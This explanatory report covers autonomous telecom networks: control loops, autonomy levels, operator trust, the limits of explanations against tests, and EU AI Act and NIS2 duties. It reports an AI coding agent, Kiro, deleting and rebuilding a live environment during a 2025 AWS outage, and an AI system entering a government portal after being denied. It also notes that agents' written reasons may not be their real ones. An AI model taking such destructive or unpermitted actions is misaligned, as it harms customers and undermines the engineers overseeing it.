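# Explainability and operator trust in autonomous networks: what causal reasoning adds to post-hoc explanation

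## What an autonomous network decides, and who oversees it

An autonomous network is a telecommunications network whose software monitors the network, chooses actions and carries them out, within limits that people have set. The term covers mobile networks, fixed broadband and the data networks that connect them. Telecom companies have automated parts of this work for decades, mostly with scripts that run commands somebody would otherwise have typed. The newer step is to let the software make decisions too, such as which equipment to switch off overnight or what to try first when a link fails.

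In this report, the *operator* is the company that runs a network, such as T-Mobile or China Mobile, and the *engineer* is the person who supervises, approves or reverses what the software does. Technical writing often uses "operator" for both, which is confusing because they face different problems. The operator decides how much authority to give the software and answers to customers and regulators for the result, while the engineer has to judge a particular decision, often in a few minutes.

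The usual argument for letting a network make its own decisions is the volume of incidents. TM Forum's *Cross-Industry Autonomous Networks* (2019), a report from an association of operators and their suppliers, considers a network with 10,000 nodes serving 10 million endpoints. If both numbers grew fivefold, the report estimates, incidents would rise from about 400 an hour to as many as 10,000. The estimate seems to multiply the two growth factors, which is a generous assumption, but even 400 an hour means one incident every nine seconds.

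### The decisions

A mobile network connects to phones through base stations. Each base station serves one or more cells, which are the areas its antennas cover. It may serve a cell on several carriers, which are separate blocks of radio spectrum. Using more carriers increases both capacity and electricity costs.

The first decision is when to put carriers to sleep. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) describes an older practice in which experts study past traffic to find the quiet hours, write an energy-saving plan, load it into the management system and revise it from time to time. The blueprint's target is software that forecasts the daily rise and fall of traffic at each base station, writes the plan itself, sends the commands and tunes its own thresholds from the results. It should save as much energy as possible with as little harm to service as possible, but these aims conflict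 because a sleeping carrier can't carry traffic.

A second group of decisions moves traffic between cells. When one cell is crowded and its neighbour is quiet, the software can hand some phones over to the neighbour, or tilt an antenna so that the neighbour covers more ground. The 2024 standard on autonomy levels from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, lists parameters for load balancing, handover, cell reselection and scheduling that all affect one another, with a very large number of possible combinations. According to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks*, T-Mobile's autonomous network made around 30,000 antenna adjustments during a winter storm in January 2026 that left more than a million customers without power. An engineer probably could not have approved that many changes one at a time.

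Software also divides capacity among customers. 5G lets an operator split one physical network into slices, which are virtual networks with their own guarantees about speed or delay. A factory might have one slice and ordinary phones another. The controller decides how much capacity each slice gets, and when to add computing capacity ahead of an expected rise in demand. Fentazi and Ksentini's *Opening the Black Box of Zero-Touch 6G* gives an example in which an automatic scaling decision breaches a service agreement with a business customer, and the operator then owes that customer a justification.

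The software may also respond to a fault by restarting a device or rerouting traffic. It has to act quickly because faults spread. ETSI's *Study of ZSM Framework from Automation to Autonomy* (2026) describes a service interruption after which huge numbers of phones repeatedly try to reconnect, until their requests threaten the equipment that was still working. The typical responses are to throttle traffic at upstream equipment or switch the service to a standby path.

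Operators judge all of these decisions by key performance indicators (KPIs), measured quantities such as delay, dropped calls or energy use. Most improve one KPI at some risk to another. The software can easily undo many of them, for example by switching the carrier back on, but this does not restore calls that have already dropped.

### The control loop

The software makes its decisions in a closed loop, which ETSI (2021) defines as a control mechanism that monitors and regulates a set of things to achieve a specific goal. The best-known form is MAPE-K, short for monitor, analyse, plan and execute, plus knowledge.

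In the sleeping-carrier example, the monitoring stage measures the cell's traffic, delay, number of connected phones and power draw. The analysis stage interprets these measurements. It might find that the cell has been quiet for an hour and will probably stay quiet until six in the morning. The planning stage then chooses an action, such as putting one carrier to sleep until half past five, and the execution stage sends the command to the base station. All four stages draw on a shared store called knowledge, which might hold a map of which cells overlap, the operator's limits on delay, and a record of what happened on earlier nights. The loop is closed because monitoring then begins again, and the new measurements include the effects of the command. If delay climbs, the next pass can wake the carrier.

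The software may take measurements from one piece of equipment and send a command to another. For example, it may respond to a problem in one cell by changing a neighbouring cell, and the change can look arbitrary to someone watching only the neighbour.

3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, calls a control loop open when a person or another management system intervenes inside it. In a closed control loop, people set the goal and the policies and may receive status reports, but otherwise stay out. Even then, ETSI states in the 2021 specification that people should be able to change the goals, monitor performance and, where necessary, approve or reject actions. The same specification requires closed loops to log their actions and offers pause points as one way to control a loop while it runs. The log is probably more useful than the pause points, because after something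 has gone wrong it may be most of what an engineer has to work with.

### Six levels of autonomy

TM Forum grades autonomy from 0 to 5, on a scale borrowed from the one for self-driving cars. The grade depends on whether people, software, or both carry out each of five tasks. Four are the stages of the loop under slightly different names (awareness for monitoring, decision for planning), and the fifth is intent, which means setting the goal.

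| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | people | people | people | people | people |
| 1, assisted | shared | shared | people | people | people |
| 2, partial | software | shared | shared | people | people |
| 3, conditional | software | software | shared | shared | people |
| 4, high | software | software | software | software | shared |
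| 5, full | software | software | software | software | software |

At Level 1, the software runs repetitive subtasks that someone configured in advance. At Level 2, it can run a whole loop for particular pieces of equipment under fixed rules. At Level 3, it adjusts to changing conditions within some parts of the network, under policies that engineers can reprogram. The biggest change comes at Level 4, where the software uses predictions to make decisions by itself across parts of the network that used to have separate teams. Level 5 remains a goal.

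An autonomy level describes a particular job more than a whole network. TM Forum assesses "scenarios", each of which is one type of operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (Telecoms Tech News, 2026) describes how the Australian operator NBN Co, working with the equipment maker Ericsson, earned a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for keeping up service quality on its fixed wireless network during atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. The system predicts the degradation, isolates the cause, generates a fix and carries it out, and can roll the fix back automatically. It does this without human intervention "in the standard operational flow", and the article points out that this qualifier matters. An operator may hold several such validations while most of its network is at Level 2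 or 3, which is where most operators are.

### What the engineer still does at Level 4

People still set an autonomous network's objective, and the software decides how to meet it. People also still make site visits for hardware work, although TM Forum wants one visit to be enough. The blueprint's target for fault management is to automate every phase except these visits and the review of high-risk commands. Certain automatic repairs also need a manual check. When the software cannot repair a fault, it alerts the staff, who take over using a repair guide it has prepared.

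The blueprint's targets give some idea of how much work this leaves for people. For faults, the software should handle at least 90% of the types of case end to end. For radio quality, it should close more than 60% of tickets automatically, so up to four in ten could still reach a person. Telecoms Tech News cites research on 50 operators, none of which had removed the human reviewer from exception handling.

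Human oversight means a person's ability to understand, question, stop and reverse an automated decision in time. The blueprint is not entirely consistent about whether Level 4 needs it. It describes Level 3 as the stage at which machines still rely on human oversight, which implies that Level 4 does not, but its Level 4 target for faults includes human review. A fairer reading is that the engineer's job changes. At Level 2 the engineer makes the decision and so knows the reasons for it. At Level 4 the engineer mostly sees decisions that the software flagged as too risky or too difficult, along with those that turned out badly, and has to judge them without having made them.

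Under the ETSI standard, a decision that a person has reviewed outranks one that the system generated, at every level of the scale. This gives the engineer formal authority over the system but does not help them judge when to overrule it.

### Three kinds of controller

How hard that is depends partly on the controller, the software that makes the decision. In *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) divide the history of network control into three eras. Each era produced a kind of controller that is still in use.

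The oldest kind follows fixed rules. An expert writes down a condition and a response, such as putting a carrier to sleep if traffic stays below a tenth of capacity for fifteen minutes. An engineer who doubts the decision can read the rule and check whether the condition held. Optimisation programs, which search for the best setting under written constraints, are harder to follow, but an engineer can still read their goal and constraints. Fixed rules fail in situations their author did not foresee. In the 2026 study, ETSI contrasts two complaints about stuttering video. A loop with a designed response can deal with the first, where the measurements show a fault on a particular path, but not the second, where every KPI looks normal and the loop has nothing to react to.

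Trained controllers learn from data. Some are predictors, which forecast a quantity such as next hour's traffic and leave a separate planning step to act on the forecast. Fentazi and Ksentini report that recurrent neural networks, which read measurements in sequence, are the dominant type of predictor in deployed network management. Other trained controllers are reinforcement-learning policies, which choose the action directly. During training, the policy tries actions in a simulator or on a real network and receives a numerical reward after each, such as the energy saved minus a penalty for delay. Over many trials, it comes to favour actions that earn higher rewards. The result is usually a large set of numerical weights, and an engineer cannot read the reason for a particular decision from them.

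The newest kind is the language-model agent, a program built around a large language model that can call software tools. It can take a request in ordinary words, search logs and past tickets, and draft a configuration change in several steps. It can also write out reasons for what it did, which the other two kinds cannot do unaided, though these may not be the real reasons. Accounts differ on how much such agents may do. In the systems that Zhang and colleagues survey, the model proposes actions and other software checks, authorises and executes them. ETSI's 2026 study describes AI applications in networks as moving from supporting tools to "core executors". That study is mainly about where network management should go next, so the survey is probably the better guide to current practice.

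Any of the three kinds of controller may be limited to giving advice, need approval for each change, or act alone within an agreed scope. A three-line rule can act unsupervised, while a far more capable language model may be limited to suggestions. The kinds also have no fixed ranking in quality. For some tasks, as Zhang and colleagues note, an optimisation program is easier to audit than a learned policy and respects constraints better. Systems can also combine them. For example, a neural network may forecast the load, a rule may compare the forecast with a threshold, and a language model may write up the result for the engineer.

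### The running example

This invented example is small enough to check by hand. An operator has a group of cells with two carriers each. The first carrier is always on, and the second can sleep to save energy. Each hour, a controller decides whether the second carrier sleeps, based mostly on the cell's load. Load here means the amount of data customers are trying to move through the cell, regardless of how much capacity is switched on. The operator has promised customers that delay will stay under a limit, and an hour in which average delay goes over that limit counts as a delay violation.

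A customer complains, and an engineer checks the log. In the hour in question, the second carrier was asleep and the delay was over the limit. The engineer could leave the controller alone, tighten the conditions under which it may put a carrier to sleep, or forbid sleep in that cell. Before choosing, the engineer wants to know whether the sleeping carrier caused the excess delay. The log holds 1,000 cell-hours, where a cell-hour is one cell over one hour.

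| Load | Second carrier | Cell-hours | Delay violations | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | asleep | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Low | awake | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| High | asleep | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| High | awake | 400 | 80 | 20% |

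## Why network operators hold back from automated decisions

The engineer in the example could forbid the controller to put carriers to sleep in one cell, and the operator could forbid it everywhere. People in the industry usually say that how much freedom to give the software is a question of trust. But "trust" covers several things, and some of operators' reasons for caution have little to do with whether anyone understands the software.

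### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with automatic systems, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and could leave the person worse off. The agent may be a person or a machine. This definition is widely used.

Trust is an attitude, and it doesn't always determine whether a person relies on automation. An engineer may distrust a controller but let it run because 400 incidents an hour are too many to handle manually. Another may trust it but lack the time to set it up. Reliance also depends on self-confidence. Lee and See report that people who are sure of their own skill and doubt the automation tend to choose manual control. So a network operator can't measure trust just by counting how many automated decisions its engineers accept.

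Lee and See call automation trustworthy if it performs efficiently and reliably, and *trustable* if people can accurately judge its abilities and limits. A system can easily be one without the other. For example, the best-performing algorithm may be so complex that nobody can tell when it will fail. Lee and See suggest that a simpler, less capable algorithm might sometimes give better results when people have to work with it.

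Appropriate reliance means accepting an automated decision when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. In a 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley describe two ways to fail at this, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which includes accepting wrong decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its crew did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned. Disuse is failing to use automation that would have helped, as when workers in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

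Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse of automation on false alarms, which often happen because designers forget how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault occurs in one cell-hour in a thousand, and a detector catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of healthy cell-hours. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, so it is fairly reasonable for an engineer to start ignoring them.

More trust is an improvement only where the controller deserves it. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust, "not greater trust". In an invented example, a controller makes 1,000 decisions, of which 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Before the operator adds explanations, engineers accept 870 of the right decisions and 30 of the wrong ones. Afterwards they accept 940 and 40, so acceptance rises from 90% to 98%. They override 70 fewer right decisions but accept 10 more wrong ones. If accepting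 a wrong decision does more than seven times as much harm as overriding a right one, the explanations have made things worse. In a network it could easily do that much harm, since overriding a right decision may only waste some electricity.

Trust can also be too general. Lee and See use *specificity* to mean how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An engineer might reasonably trust a controller on ordinary weeknights but doubt it on the night of a football final.

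Security engineers use "trust" in another sense. *Context-Aware Trust Management for Autonomous Networks* (Cho, Abdelrazek and El Malki, 2026) proposes that software give each network function a trust score between 0 and 1. The score is a weighted average of security measures, such as the share of systems with up-to-date patches, and the network relies on the function as long as the score reaches a threshold. If scores stay below the threshold, the scheme can lower it so that a critical function keeps running while staff fix it. This means relying on a function without much trust in it, which is probably the right choice when the network can't do without that function. But the score measures security, not the quality of decisions, so even a perfectly secure controller can make a bad decision, such as putting the wrong carrier to sleep.

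### What operators are cautious about

AT&T's chief technology officer, Jeremy Legg, told Reuters that full AI control of network operations is still years away because complex failures still need people (EconoTimes, *AT&T, T-Mobile Expand AI Network Tasks*, 2026). Deutsche Telekom wants increasingly autonomous networks but is keeping human approval for critical changes, according to Tomás (*Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, 2026). The GSMA (2026), the mobile industry's trade association, describes a "dark" operations centre that needs no staff and says the industry is a long way from having one. The 50 operators that still have human reviewers for exceptions are consistent with these accounts, though that finding does not show why they keep them.

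Some of the delay has nothing to do with trust. RCR Wireless News' *AT&T at MWC* reports that old equipment is also a barrier to automation at AT&T. The other reasons for delay are easy to confuse, but they need different remedies.

An engineer cannot read a trained model's reasons from its weights. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are one thing*, reports that TM Forum wants to turn trust into proof, and asks how much autonomy an operator can safely give an agent without being able to prove what the agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. Only the "why" calls for an explanation. A good log shows what the agent did, and comparing the log with the agent's permissions shows whether it stayed within them. Pearce's example, an AI system that got into an Australian government portal after its first request had been denied, mainly raises a worry about limits.

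An automated decision can cause problems elsewhere in the network. When a carrier sleeps, some phones may move to a neighbouring cell and crowd it, even though every KPI in the first cell looks fine. Two controllers can also work against each other if one concentrates traffic to save energy and the other spreads it out. This can happen even when the software isn't opaque. In October 2025, processes in a database at Amazon Web Services (AWS) fell out of sync and triggered a bug that disrupted Reddit, Snapchat and Lloyds Bank, among others. Capacity's *AWS outage linked to its own AI tools* (2026) notes that many of these processes normally run without human involvement. Legg raised a related worry that the risks from other companies' software and AI agents extend beyond AT&T's own systems.

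When operators decide what to automate, they seem to look mainly at how much damage one bad change could do. An engineer who mistypes a setting may spoil one base station, but the same mistake in a controller's policy can spoil thousands before anyone notices. T-Mobile let software make more than 11,000 capacity adjustments across 12 cities during the 2026 World Cup, according to *T-Mobile uses AI to reshape network investment and resilience* (Tomás, 2026). Most such adjustments presumably affect a small area and are easy to reverse. Deutsche Telekom's rule about critical changes similarly distinguishes changes by the harm they could do, and neither company's policy depends on how easy the software is to understand.

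Operators are also losing the option of making changes in the middle of the night, which limited the harm from bad ones. In Fierce Network's *MWC 2026* (2026), T-Mobile's technology chief says the company can no longer shut the network down from 2 to 4 a.m. because fixed wireless customers expect internet access at all hours.

Unclear accountability is one reason operators hold back from automated decisions. AT&T says its agents work with human checkpoints, logged actions and role-based access controls. In an AT&T example described by EconoTimes, agents triage an incident and prepare a repair for an engineer to review. If the repair goes wrong, responsibility could fall on the engineer who approved it, the supplier that may have built the agent, or the operator that chose to use both. Outsiders will probably hold the operator responsible. AT&T paid $13 million to settle a case with the Federal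 Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, over a data breach in a supplier's cloud system. That case didn't concern an automated decision, but it shows that an operator can still be held responsible when a supplier's system fails.

Engineers can lose practice when their work is automated, a problem Bainbridge (1983) describes in process plants and aircraft in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate what is easy to automate and leave people the rest, including emergencies. Skills fade without use, so the person who takes over in an emergency is out of practice when the job is hardest. That person also doesn't know the current state of the system. Bainbridge notes that manual controllers would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone called in by an alarm has no time to do this.

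Having engineers monitor the automation is not a dependable safeguard. Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures in reliable automation, while people whose only task was to monitor it caught nearly all of them. Better software makes the problem worse because it gives engineers even less practice. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training.

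### The AWS outage of December 2025

The best-known recent case of an AI agent breaking a live system comes from cloud computing, which faces many of the same problems as telecoms. In mid-December 2025, part of AWS failed for about 13 hours. Capacity, following the Financial Times, reports that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, to change a system that customers used, and Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. The Decoder adds that Amazon employees confirmed a second incident involving another Amazon AI tool. One senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" because engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening.

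Amazon rejects this account. It told Capacity that user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", caused the outage, and that the outage affected only a cloud cost tracker for customers in one of two regions in mainland China. It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before acting. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as saying it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved".

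The two accounts are compatible, because the agent's permissions allowed the outage and its decision caused it. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but it had the permissions of the engineer using it, which were broader than anyone intended. Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage. Its employees also have a point, since most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it.

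An explanation would probably not have stopped Kiro from deleting and rebuilding the environment. One written afterwards would have come too late, and according to the employees, nobody was checking beforehand. If someone had been, knowing what Kiro was about to do should have been enough for them to stop it, even without knowing why it chose that plan. A forecast of the consequences, such as how many hours customers would lose the service, would have been more useful than Kiro's reasoning. A persuasive explanation might even have done harm by making a drastic step sound routine.

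Amazon says it has responded with many safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. This means a second person reviews the change, whether a person or an agent proposed it.

### The argument that trust requires understanding

Much of the interest in explainable networks rests on the idea that operators must understand automated decisions before they can trust them. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

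1. An operator should let a controller act alone only if it has good reason to expect acceptable decisions, including in situations that have not come up before.
2. Tests and past results give such a reason only for situations like those the controller has already met.
3. For other situations, the only good reason is knowledge of how the controller makes its decisions.
4. Nobody can get this knowledge by reading a trained model's weights, so the operator needs an explanation.

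If all four hold, an operator should not let a trained controller act alone without an explanation.

The first premise is too strong. An operator can reasonably let a controller make mistakes that do little harm and are easy to undo, as is often the case when it puts a carrier to sleep for an hour in a quiet cell. The premise is much more plausible for changes that could cut off service across a region. The second premise seems right. Networks keep getting new equipment, new kinds of traffic and new faults, so a controller's good record from last year may not predict how it will perform now.

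The third premise is the weakest, because operators have ways other than understanding to deal with an unfamiliar situation. They can forbid the controller to act in it or limit what it can do there. Lee and See's account of trust also counts against this premise. They argue that people need trust because complex automation makes a complete understanding impractical. In their account, trust can rest on the automation's performance (what it has done), its process (how it works) or its purpose (what its designers built it for). Explanations mostly supply information about process.

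On their account, understanding how the automation works still matters. Trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile, and people will keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. An engineer who knows that the sleep controller performs badly on public holidays can override it on those days and leave it running on the others. The engineer could not identify those days from a success rate alone.

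The fourth premise also assumes that the explanation describes what the model actually does. A clear but wrong explanation could leave the operator worse off than no explanation, because it would raise trust without good reason.

The argument is stronger when limited to single decisions. Bainbridge points out that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by methods, and at a speed, that people can follow. Otherwise someone who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement starts. This applies to the engineer who gets a few flagged cases a day, but not to the 30,000 storm adjustments. Bainbridge doubts that people can check a computer's decisions in real time at all. She also asks whose judgement should count when people and the software disagree, if the operator installed the software because it does better than people.

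### The case for relying on tests instead

The opposing view is that operators could rely on a controller without explanations, since they already rely on people whose reasoning they cannot inspect. Lee and See cite research finding that the public trusts engineers because of the education and regulation behind the profession, regardless of what it knows about any particular engineer. Operators could similarly rely on a controller because of its tests, limits and results. Unlike explanations, these concern what the controller does. An engineer might accept a bad decision because the explanation is convincing, but the explanation would not change the result of a failed test.

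The simplest test is an automatic check before a change goes live. Separate software compares the proposed change with written rules, such as never putting a carrier to sleep while a neighbouring site is down. Formal network verification goes further by turning the configuration of the network's routers and firewalls into a mathematical model of where each packet of data would go. The verifier then tries to prove that a property holds for every possible packet, for example that no traffic loops. If the proof fails, the verifier can usually produce a packet that breaks the rule, and the operator can block the change. The proof holds whatever the controller's reasons were. But it covers only properties that someone has thought to write down, and it works much better for checking where traffic can go than for checking delay, which depends on how much traffic customers send.

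To deal with delay, an operator can try the change in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network that is updated with real measurements. In IEEE ComSoc's *AT&T and AWS to deliver last mile connectivity for AI workloads* (2026), an AT&T vice-president says that combining the company's simulation tool, the Geo Modeler, with AI-driven control will prepare AT&T for hurricanes and packed stadiums. AT&T is promoting its own product, but rehearsing rare events is a sensible use for a simulator. However, as Bainbridge pointed out about simulators for training staff, nobody can simulate a fault they don't know about.

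Gradual rollout can catch faults that nobody foresaw. The operator applies a new policy to ten cells, compares their KPIs with those of similar cells, and extends it to a hundred only if nothing has gone wrong. Rollback, the automatic return to the previous settings, then limits how long a bad change lasts. Rollback works well for antenna tilts and sleeping carriers, but badly for changes that destroy something, such as deleting a live environment.

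The last part of the case is the track record. The Finnish operator Elisa says AI automation has cut its network incidents by over 80% (Tomás, 2026). A figure like that can justify relying on the automation only if the company says what it counts as an incident, what period it compares with and what else changed. T-Mobile's storm figures show why such details matter. The company said 68% of customers who lost coverage had it back within one hour and 98% within eight. Reuters, according to EconoTimes, reported that T-Mobile's technology chief gave figures of about 66% and 90%. The company also sent out generators, so neither set of figures measures the effect of the antenna adjustments alone.

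Even a perfect record is limited evidence of reliability. If the true rate of serious failures is *p*, the chance of *n* independent decisions in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if none of T-Mobile's 30,000 storm adjustments had caused a serious failure, the company could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in 10,000. At exactly that rate, it should still expect about one serious failure in its 11,000 World Cup adjustments. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take three million decisions without a serious failure. This calculation is also too optimistic, because the storm adjustments were not really independent. They shared the same software and weather, so a single flaw could have affected thousands of them.

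These remedies answer some reasons for caution much better than others.

| Reason for caution | Remedies that need no explanation | How well they answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | Verification, track record | Well for written rules and familiar conditions, poorly for new ones |
| Side effects elsewhere | Simulation, gradual rollout | Fairly well, if the operator also measures the neighbouring cells |
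| Reach of one bad change | Access limits, gradual rollout, rollback | Very well for changes that can be undone |
| Unclear accountability | Logs, access limits | They show who allowed what, but not whether it caused the harm |
| Engineers losing practice | None of the tests | Engineers need regular practice |

Bainbridge suggests making up for lost practice by having operators run the system by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if that is too risky. Lee and See describe an experiment in which ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's ability to spot later failures. Reading explanations may keep some knowledge fresh, but it is not the same as manual practice.

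The opposing view is therefore largely right about reach, which seems to matter most to operators. It is weaker on accountability, as the complaint about the sleeping carrier shows. Even if the controller passed every check, the operator introduced it ten cells at a time, and the engineer can wake the carrier at once, the engineer still has to decide whether to change the rule for that cell. That decision depends partly on whether the sleeping carrier caused the delay in that hour, which earlier tests of the controller cannot establish.

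## What the law asks to be explained

The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that came into force in August 2024, contains duties to explain automated decisions, but they probably don't apply to most network controllers, and they mainly concern how people use a system's output. Papers on explainable networks often say that the Act requires operators to explain such decisions, usually without naming an article. The laws on outages are more relevant to the engineer's question about the sleeping carrier, because they require the operator to report what caused an incident.

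### Which controllers are high-risk

The Act's duties on transparency and human oversight cover only high-risk AI systems. Software that only follows rules written by people is not an AI system under the Act, so a fixed-rule controller probably falls outside it, however much damage it could do. Trained controllers and language-model agents are AI systems, but they are not automatically high-risk.

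Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 2 covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public telecoms networks, but a controller in such a network is high-risk only if it is a safety component.

Recital 55, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, describes safety components of critical infrastructure. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, these components directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity, or the health and safety of people and property, but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". One example is a fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. The centre could run without the alarm but would be less safe. Software that allocates radio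 capacity fits this description poorly, because it is part of how the network functions and protects nobody from physical harm.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended Act, software can count as a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or because of what happens if it fails. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the failure test can cover systems that at first seem unrelated to safety.

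The European Commission published *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) in May. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the draft adds the condition that the organisation using the system must be officially designated a "critical entity" under a separate directive. The same controller could therefore be high-risk at a national operator but not at a small one.

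### The energy-saving controller as a test case

The sleep controller in the running example is meant to save energy while keeping delay under a limit, which is not a safety purpose. A new paragraph, Article 6(1a), excludes systems used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which gives examples from the draft, also puts network optimisation and load prediction outside the high-risk class.

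The consequences of failure are harder to judge. Under Article 6(1b), the exclusion does not apply to any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety". In the example, the first carrier always stays on, so a bad decision slows the cell down, but customers should still be able to call an ambulance. The controller is therefore probably not high-risk.

The case would be closer if the controller could switch off every carrier in a cell that no neighbour covers. The Commission's examples support either answer. They include a traffic-light control system, partly because its malfunction could obstruct ambulances, but exclude software that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. Errors in that software could affect the supply, but it has no direct link to the harm. An outage harms only people who need help while the cell is down, so its link to harm is less direct than that of a wrong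 green light. But if the outage covers a large city for several hours, somebody will almost certainly need help.

| Controller | Probably high-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts traffic | No | The Commission's draft excludes load prediction |
| Puts a second carrier to sleep | No | The first carrier can still take emergency calls |
| Tilts antennas or moves phones between cells | Usually not | It optimises the network, though a bad tilt could leave a gap in coverage |
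| Switches off whole sites | Unclear | Its failure could stop people calling for help |
| Routes emergency calls | Unclear, but the strongest case among these network functions | Its failure affects emergency calls directly |
| Controls fire alarms in a data centre | Yes | The Commission's draft includes it |

Even the last row assumes that the operator is a critical entity.

An operator can't take a controller out of the high-risk class just by having an engineer approve its decisions. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that, under the draft, classification depends on a system's intended purpose, so human involvement doesn't prevent a high-risk classification. The examples are less clear-cut, since the Commission excludes a tool that warns of power cuts partly because it only gives staff more options and doesn't act by itself. The Act also has an exception for merely preparatory tasks, but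 according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system that makes a specific recommendation goes beyond preparation. An agent that drafts a repair for an engineer to approve probably couldn't use this exception.

The Act has another high-risk category for safety components of regulated products, which include radio equipment such as base stations. This category applies only if the product needs an outside safety assessment. Under the Omnibus, an assessment does not count if it is required solely because of risks that don't affect health or safety, such as radio interference. This probably keeps most base-station software out of this category too.

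### What the Act requires for high-risk systems

For the systems it covers, the Act divides duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. An operator is the deployer of a controller it buys, and both provider and deployer of one it builds for its own use.

Under Article 13, the provider must make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply clear and complete instructions. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* identifies the parts of the article that concern explanation, one of which requires the instructions to describe, "where applicable", any ability the system has to provide information relevant to explaining its output. If the system can explain its outputs, the instructions must cover that ability, but the clause doesn't require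 every system to have it.

Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

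The article mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what may help with the third of these. All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight must match the system's risks and degree of autonomy. An engineer would not have to approve every antenna adjustment in a storm, but would need to be able to halt them. A safe state may be hard to define. For a sleep controller, it is fairly obviously the state with all carriers awake, but stopping a controller halfway through rerouting traffic could be worse than letting it finish.

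Making people aware of automation bias does not necessarily reduce it. The AI Act also puts the duty to raise awareness mainly on the provider, although the deployer, here the network operator, decides how many cases each engineer reviews and how quickly. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) calls this division of responsibility between provider and deployer asymmetric.

Article 86 comes closest to a general right to an explanation. It lets a person affected by certain high-risk decisions obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But it expressly excludes systems under point 2 of Annex III, so a customer could not use it to demand an explanation even if the sleep controller were high-risk. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives a separate right to an explanation of some fully automated decisions about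 individuals. AlgoSoc argues that this right takes precedence over Article 86 where it applies. The GDPR right could cover software that closes a customer's account, but it probably doesn't cover a decision about a carrier, because that isn't a decision about a particular person.

The duties for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline. Systems already in use by December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must bring theirs into line by August 2030. New copies of an existing model are also exempt while its design stays the same. It isn't obvious whether retraining a controller on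 new data changes its design. If it doesn't, an operator could run an Annex III controller for years without Articles 13 and 14 applying to it.

If the sleep controller is a trained model, Article 4, which covers any AI system, already requires its provider and deployer to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. They don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

### Reporting the cause of an outage

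Outage laws apply even when software made the decision that led to the outage. The main one in the EU is NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states put into national law and that covers telecoms operators. Under NIS2, any event that compromises the availability of a service can be an incident, even if there was no attack. Bayern Innovativ's *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that NIS2 remains in full force alongside the AI Act.

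For a significant incident, NIS2 requires the operator to send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The final report must describe the incident, its severity and the measures taken, along with the type of threat or "root cause that is likely to have triggered the incident". The operator can therefore give a probable cause without proving it.

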